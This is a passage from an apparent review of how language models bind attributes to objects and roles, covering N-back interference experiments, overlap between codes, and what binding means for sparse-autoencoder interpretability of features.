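If the correct item is present but the model doesn't select it, the other items may be interfering. Psychologists study this kind of interference with the N-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Xiong (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that pretrained models have limits like those of people on such tasks. A small two-layer transformer can learn to solve the tasks perfectly, so the architecture doesn't impose these limits.

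*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) investigated the cause of these errors in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Most false alarms came from *lures*, which are letters that match a letter in a nearby but wrong place. With N = 2, the median model reported a match for 79% of lures that were one place off, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters. A lure error is a kind of binding error, since the model recognises the letter but links it to the wrong place.

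When models missed a true match, their most important heads had attended to the right letter in all but 7% to 16% of cases. This is evidence against the explanation that attention spreads to neighbouring letters because the model can't locate the right one precisely. On lures, the heads mostly attended to the lure, presumably because they search for the current letter wherever it occurs. The model then has to determine whether that letter was in the right place. A linear probe could tell matches from lures almost perfectly from the model's activations, even though the model's answers hardly distinguished them.

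Gong then intervened on the models and measured their *sensitivity*, which is the distance between their responses to matches and non-matches, in units of the spread. A sensitivity of 0 means chance performance. Making the three most important heads attend more sharply raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05. For the other intervention, Gong found the 19 directions that distinguish the average activations of the 20 letters, then removed half of this letter information from every earlier item except the correct one, in every layer. This raised sensitivity by a median of 0.60, with improvements in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In Qwen2.5-14B with N = 3, sensitivity rose from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

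This is the best causal evidence here that the content of other items produces binding errors. It is less clear that overlapping codes are responsible, because removing letter information also weakens the lures, which makes the task easier however the model represents them. A test of overlap would keep all the letters readable but move those at different places into separate directions. The comparison with sharper attention is also uneven, because sharpening affected three heads while removing letter information affected the whole model. But when Gong changed the sharpness of every head, sharper attention was best in only two of 30 cases, so imprecise attention is unlikely to be the main problem.

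Items compete in a similar way when a text keeps updating the same value. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models became worse at reporting the latest value as more outdated ones came before it. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared this with the reverse problem, in which later values interfere with recalling the first one. Model size explained 49% of the differences between models in how well they retained the first value, but only 6% for the latest. The paper suggests that larger models have more nearly orthogonal slots, so early values can survive later updates. But if a shortage of such slots caused both problems, size should help with both, so something else seems to limit recall of the latest value.

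### Overlap between attributes and between roles

These results seem to point in different directions. Overlap goes with errors in combining concepts, yet it barely predicts which bindings a model will forget. The two kinds of orthogonality from the first section explain how both can be true. Let x₁ and x₂ be how red two objects are, and y₁ and y₂ how square they are. If one vector represents both objects, a reader for the redness of the first returns

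x₁ + c·x₂ + e·y₁ + f·y₂

Here c is the subspace correlation. The coefficients e and f are overlaps between different attributes, where e is the overlap with the squareness of the same object and f is the overlap with the squareness of the other object.

The term e·y₁ is present even with only one object, so it can cause composition errors but not binding errors. Compositional interference measures this kind of overlap, and the theorem of Uselis and colleagues requires it to be zero. The term c·x₂ appears only when there is a second object and, as before, can either confuse the two objects or support generalisation. The reader returns c·x₂ + f·y₂ when applied to the second object alone, so generalisation across roles depends on c, and f only adds noise.

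A model can therefore reduce the overlap between attributes and still apply what it has learned about one role to another. Colour and shape are orthogonal in both the four-vector code and the eight-dimensional code from the first section, but only the eight-dimensional code keeps the binding. A low score for compositional interference can't distinguish the two codes.

Recalling facts in several languages involves both kinds of overlap. If the vectors for "the capital of Spain" are similar in English and Spanish, a model can use what it learned in one language when answering in the other. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes inconsistent answers to too little of this overlap between roles. They measured the overlap between a fact and a language, and found more errors when it was greater. The same model could therefore benefit from more overlap between roles and less overlap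 between facts and languages.

Overlap between attributes can still contribute to binding errors by adding noise. In the earlier two-value model, noise caused frequent swaps only when the codes for the two roles were nearly parallel. A few attributes may be enough to produce that much noise. If eight others are active at strength 1, and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the one the model is reading, the interference is about 0.28 when the signs are random. Uselis and colleagues measured cosines of about that size in image models. The interference is almost as large as that from a thousand active features in the earlier example, where the overlaps were ten times smaller.

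## What binding does to the interpretability of features

Interpretability researchers often describe what a model represents at a point in a text by listing the active features, which they usually find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For a text about a red square and a blue circle, the list might contain "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". Each feature is easy to understand, and "red" is general because it responds to everything red. But the list would be the same for a blue square and a red circle. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum of feature vectors as a capybara perched on a duck.

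*Formalizing the Binding Problem* offers a way to measure what such a list leaves out:

binding information beyond features = (information about which objects are present) − (information about which features are present)

Both terms refer to what an ideal reader could recover from the model's activations. The subtraction works because anyone who knows which objects are present also knows which features are present. Suppose a scene has n objects with n different colours and n different shapes, and every way of pairing the colours with the shapes is equally likely. The feature list then leaves out log₂(n!) bits of information about which colour goes with which shape, which is 1 bit for two objects and about 15 bits for eight.

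The study applied its measure to image models that, like language models, are transformers. The token that summarises the whole image held less than half of the binding information. Most of what it held was quadratic, so recovering it requires multiplying activations together. Together, the tokens for the separate parts of the image held almost all of the binding information. An SAE that examines one token at a time could therefore miss bindings that the model has kept.

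### One scene in three codes

The way a model binds also affects which features a researcher will find. Suppose that a scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and that an SAE recovers exactly the directions the model uses. The result depends on the code:

| Code | Active features | Dictionary size, 2 colours and 2 shapes | Dictionary size, 10 of each | Does the list show the binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
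| Factorised | red, blue, square, circle | 4 | 20 | No |
| Conjunctive | red square, blue circle | 4 | 100 | Yes |
| Role-specific | first red, first square, second blue, second circle | 8 | 40 | Only if the labels include the roles |

The conjunctive code gives the shortest and most informative list, but its dictionary has no feature for red. With ten shapes, a researcher would find ten features that each respond to a different red shape.

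In the role-specific code, the list contains the binding, but the researcher may lose it when naming the features. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at texts that activate it. The texts for "first red" and "second red" all mention red things, so both features might get the label "red". The list would then look like the factorised code's list.

However, an SAE doesn't always recover the model's own directions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, which can favour features that combine several concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE that learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle", because it then needs only one active feature rather than two. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this happens when two factors often occur together.

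Such combinations can mislead a researcher about binding. In the four-vector example from the first section, the scene's activation is (1, 1, 1, 1). An SAE with features for single objects could reconstruct it as "red square" plus "blue circle", using two active features instead of four. But "red circle" plus "blue square" gives the same vector, so the SAE would list the same two objects for both scenes and be wrong about one of the scenes. Its features would seem to show a binding that the model had lost. Comparing the lists for two scenes that differ only in their bindings would reveal the mistake.

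### When a combination counts as one feature

It isn't always clear whether an SAE has combined two features or found a single one. *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* had this problem with artificial data. One of the researchers later conceded that the true features in the first dataset were not the ones they had intended, so the SAE was not really learning composed features.

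The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues offers a criterion for distinguishing true features from combinations of them. In the example above, "red square" works as a single feature because red and square always have strength 1. If the square were a paler red, with the vector (½, 0, 1, 0), the closest multiple of the "red square" direction would be (¾, 0, ¾, 0), which leaves a tenth of the squared length unexplained. The SAE would need a second active feature to represent the square exactly, so the combination would no longer reduce the number of active features. More generally, the theorem described earlier shows that if the true features combine richly enough, no exact description uses fewer active features at a time.

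Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts that an SAE whose dictionary is too small will learn blends, which they call *molecules*, of the model's true features, which they call *atoms*. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with room for only one feature would learn a blend that responds to every pet. With room for two, it would learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature would respond to pets in general. With room for three, it would learn the atoms.

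They found this pattern in features for the first letters of an input. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the feature for "a" responded to all inputs that began with "ah" but only 24% of those that began with "ab", which had a blended feature of their own. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, a single feature responded to at least 93% of the inputs in each of the four groups they examined, and each group also had a separate feature. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. Each of these had its own feature in the largest dictionary.

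This suggests a test for binding codes. If "red square" is a molecule, it should split into "red" and "square" as the dictionary grows, and those features should then persist. If the model has a conjunctive code, "red square" should persist, because its direction is not the sum of a direction shared with other red things and a direction shared with other squares.

The test has limits. No SAE can separate features that always occur together. The results also depend on how many features an SAE may activate at once. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs activate as many features as the largest one, the general feature for "a" no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. They treat the features of the largest dictionary as atoms, but these might split further in a larger one. They tested models that turn a whole text into one vector and have not yet tested residual streams.

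A general feature can also be missing because of a fault in the SAE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs trained on visual data and found that specific features often activate in place of general ones. For example, a tennis feature may stay inactive, or respond weakly, when a tennis-racket feature is active. A researcher who looked only at the tennis feature might conclude that the model does not treat the racket as related to tennis.

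### Copies and labels

Splitting molecules doesn't remove role-specific copies. The features "first red" and "second red" should both persist in larger dictionaries, so the test would count them as two atoms. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies *echo features*. Keeping two roles apart doubles the number of features (see the first section), so an SAE trained on many pairs of items should find each concept twice, once in its original direction and once in a direction the model has rotated for the second role.

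Echo features would make a catalogue of features longer and harder to understand. They could also cause what Wattenberg and Viégas call a *predict/control discrepancy*, where the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour isn't the best one for changing it. Their example is a layer that copies information about the previous token into the current one. When a harmless word follows a toxic one, a probe reading the harmless word might learn to detect toxicity from the copy alone. Removing the copy could have little effect if the model relies mostly on the original. The best intervention would change both directions by different amounts, which researchers would have to find by experiment.

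Bogdan and Lindsey's results fit this account, since changing the copied traits did not affect answers to direct questions. But they found the copies with a probe for several slots, so it is unclear whether an ordinary SAE would find them too.

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear map that pairs up many apparently redundant features. Such a map would be strong evidence of echo features, and researchers could use it to organise their catalogue of features. It would also help them read bindings, because all the features on one side of the map would belong to one role and those on the other side to another.

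Codes that multiply features together, as Smolensky's tensor products do, could lead to many more features. With *m* concepts for each of two items, there are *m*² possible products. Wattenberg and Viégas note that when Bricken and colleagues applied an SAE to a language model in 2023, they found separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. An SAE could also miss rare combinations. It might see enough examples to learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but not "inspiring architecture". Wattenberg and Viégas call such hidden features "dark matter".

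A binding ID only marks two things as belonging together, so it has no meaning in terms of the text's content. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a model could use effectively random IDs in each text, as long as different IDs were far enough apart. An SAE or a linear probe might then have no consistent pattern to learn.

Experiments on language models give more reason for optimism. Feng and Steinhardt could estimate binding IDs by averaging over many texts, which would not have worked if the IDs had been random each time. Dai and colleagues found that the IDs followed the order of mention. An SAE could therefore learn a feature such as "second in the list". To find a binding, however, a researcher would still need to compare the features active at different tokens and notice that this one was active at both the token for Bob and the token for Thailand.

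Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural. They assume that the rotated copies are nearly orthogonal to the originals and that an SAE finds every feature the model uses, which is often far from true.

### Recognising features in new combinations

If a feature is general, a researcher should be able to detect it in combinations that were not in the data used to find it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with artificial data whose true features they knew. In the simplest version, three features share two dimensions, and at most two are active at once. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, while the test data contain features 1 and 3 together. The task is to tell whether feature 1 has a strength above ½.

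The 120-degree arrangement from the first section shows how a linear probe can be perfect in training and still fail this test. The three directions add up to zero, so a linear probe's responses to them must also add up to zero. To detect feature 1 without being affected by feature 2, the probe must respond to them with 1 and 0. Its response to feature 3 is then −1, so it returns

(strength of feature 1) − (strength of feature 3)

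Feature 3 never occurs with feature 1 in training, so the probe is always right there even though it subtracts feature 3. In the new combination, if feature 1 has strength 0.9 and feature 3 has strength 0.6, the probe returns 0.3 and misses feature 1. If both strengths are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the cases where feature 1 is above ½.

A sparse-coding algorithm given the true directions would get all of these cases right. Each point in the plane can be written in only one way as a positive combination of at most two of the three features, so the algorithm would recover 0.9 and 0.6. The activation contains the information, but the probe has learned a rule that works only for the training combinations.

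Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a classifier may also fail because it has learned to rely partly on feature 2, which always occurs with feature 1 in training. Their larger experiments had up to 10,000 features. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in testing.

An SAE is nonlinear, so it could in principle avoid the probe's mistake. It has an *encoder* that chooses which features are active and a dictionary of feature directions. To find out which part caused the SAEs' errors, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a sparse-coding algorithm. They then measured the average correlation between the recovered and true feature strengths, where 1 is perfect. The correlation stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4 for most SAEs, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding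 that had learned its own dictionary. Most of the SAEs' directions were wrong, so a better encoder could not recover the true features.

More data did not solve the problem either. With 100 features, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, sparse coding needed about a thousand examples to reach a correlation of 0.98. Two types of SAE levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45, and a third got worse with more data. One of the two that levelled off was the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Elsewhere in the paper it reaches about 0.87 at this size, with 90% of its directions close to the true ones, so it may not always fail on small problems.

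The TopK SAE failed on large problems. With 5,000 features, it activated about the right number, but only around 3% of those were correct. Sparse coding did not learn the right directions at this size either. The encoder probably also contributed to the failure, since replacing it led to consistent improvements in a separate comparison.

### What the failures reveal about models

These failures come from the tools and not from a language model, because the activations were random mixtures of known features. Sparse coding handled new combinations well when it was given the true directions, so the activations contained the information that the SAEs missed. So if an SAE's feature for red fails to respond to a red triangle, that is weak evidence that the model has no general code for red.

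A method that detects one feature reliably may not have found the rest. With 10,000 features, a linear probe still ranked inputs well by whether feature 1 was strong, scoring about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. But the average correlation between its estimates and the true strengths of all the features was only 0.07.

Tests on real models have not shown how serious the problem is. On the eight text-classification tasks described earlier, SAE features averaged 94.6% on Gemma-2-2B, about one point less than sparse coding or linear probes. On Pythia-70M, sparse coding averaged 92.4% and the other two methods 92.2%, a difference within the uncertainty. None of these tasks held out combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does so for concepts in natural language.

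The artificial tests also did not include binding. Each input contained one set of features, with nothing to indicate that some belonged to one object and some to another. Even a method that recovered every feature's strength perfectly would therefore produce only a list of features and their strengths, with no grouping by object.

### Pushing features apart

Researchers could change a model so that its features overlap less, instead of improving the tools. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B. They further trained an SAE with 65,536 features, penalising the squared overlaps between its directions. They then fixed those directions, inserted the SAE halfway through the model and trained the model to adapt to it. Everything that reached the later layers passed through the SAE, which allowed 20 active features per token.

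Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between the strictest penalty on overlap and no penalty. If overlap helped the model generalise, removing it should have lowered accuracy. The features were also about as easy to interpret across penalties. Another language model matched descriptions of features to one of five text snippets correctly 37% to 47% of the time (chance is 20%), with no significant difference between penalties.

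The main benefit was more precise control. Miller and colleagues found features for 12 male first names and swapped them in 30 problems, for 3,960 combinations. They wanted the new name to appear in the solution without disturbing the reasoning. It appeared 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without one, and the answers were about equally accurate. When they replaced the feature for Mike with one for aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem.

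There is weaker evidence that the swaps disturbed the rest of the solution less with a penalty than without one. On average, 77.3% of the original solution reappeared in the same order with the strictest penalty, compared with 76.3% with no penalty. With each of the two milder penalties, the average was below 76.3%.

The penalty cannot have removed superposition. The model has 2,304 dimensions, so by the lower bound from the first section, 65,536 features must have a typical cosine of at least 0.02. Random directions have a typical cosine only slightly higher than that. The penalty could therefore help mainly by separating features that overlapped much more than chance, and the SAE without a penalty did have larger overlaps. Some of these may have been between related features, like the clusters that Prieto and colleagues found. If so, the model could solve these problems without that overlap.

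This is evidence against the idea that all overlap is useful, but it is weaker evidence about the tradeoff between binding and generalisation. The model's additional training included reworded problems from GSM8K's training set, so it had plenty of practice on similar problems. If the tradeoff holds, the model should transfer less well to unfamiliar roles, which a test on familiar kinds of problem might not reveal. The penalty also treats all features alike. It would push apart the codes for red and square, which should reduce errors, but it would also push apart any copies of red in different roles, which could make transfer harder.

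The name swaps do not test binding either, because the answer to each problem was the same whatever the character was called. A better test would give two people different amounts of money, replace the feature for one person's name with the feature for a new name, and ask how much each person has. If the intervention changed only the name, the model's answer would pair the new name with the old name's amount.

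### General features and readable bindings

A factorised feature for red responds to red things of every shape. This makes it easy to interpret, because one short description covers all its uses, and general, because anything the model learns about it can apply to a new shape. This link between interpretability and generality is inferred from how the code works, since none of these studies measured both properties for the same features.

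A feature that is easy to interpret is not always general. "Red square", for example, is as easy to understand as "red" but applies to fewer things. A general feature can also look specific if an SAE has blended it with others.

Neither property ensures that a researcher can read the bindings. The factorised list in the table is the most general of the three and the only one that contains no binding. Replacing it with conjunctive features would make the bindings visible but lose the shared feature for red. A researcher who wants both shared features and readable bindings has to look for what connects the features, such as roles or labels. Dai and colleagues, for example, read an entity's number from the token "female" and used it to tell whether the text had described the nurse or the chief executive as female.
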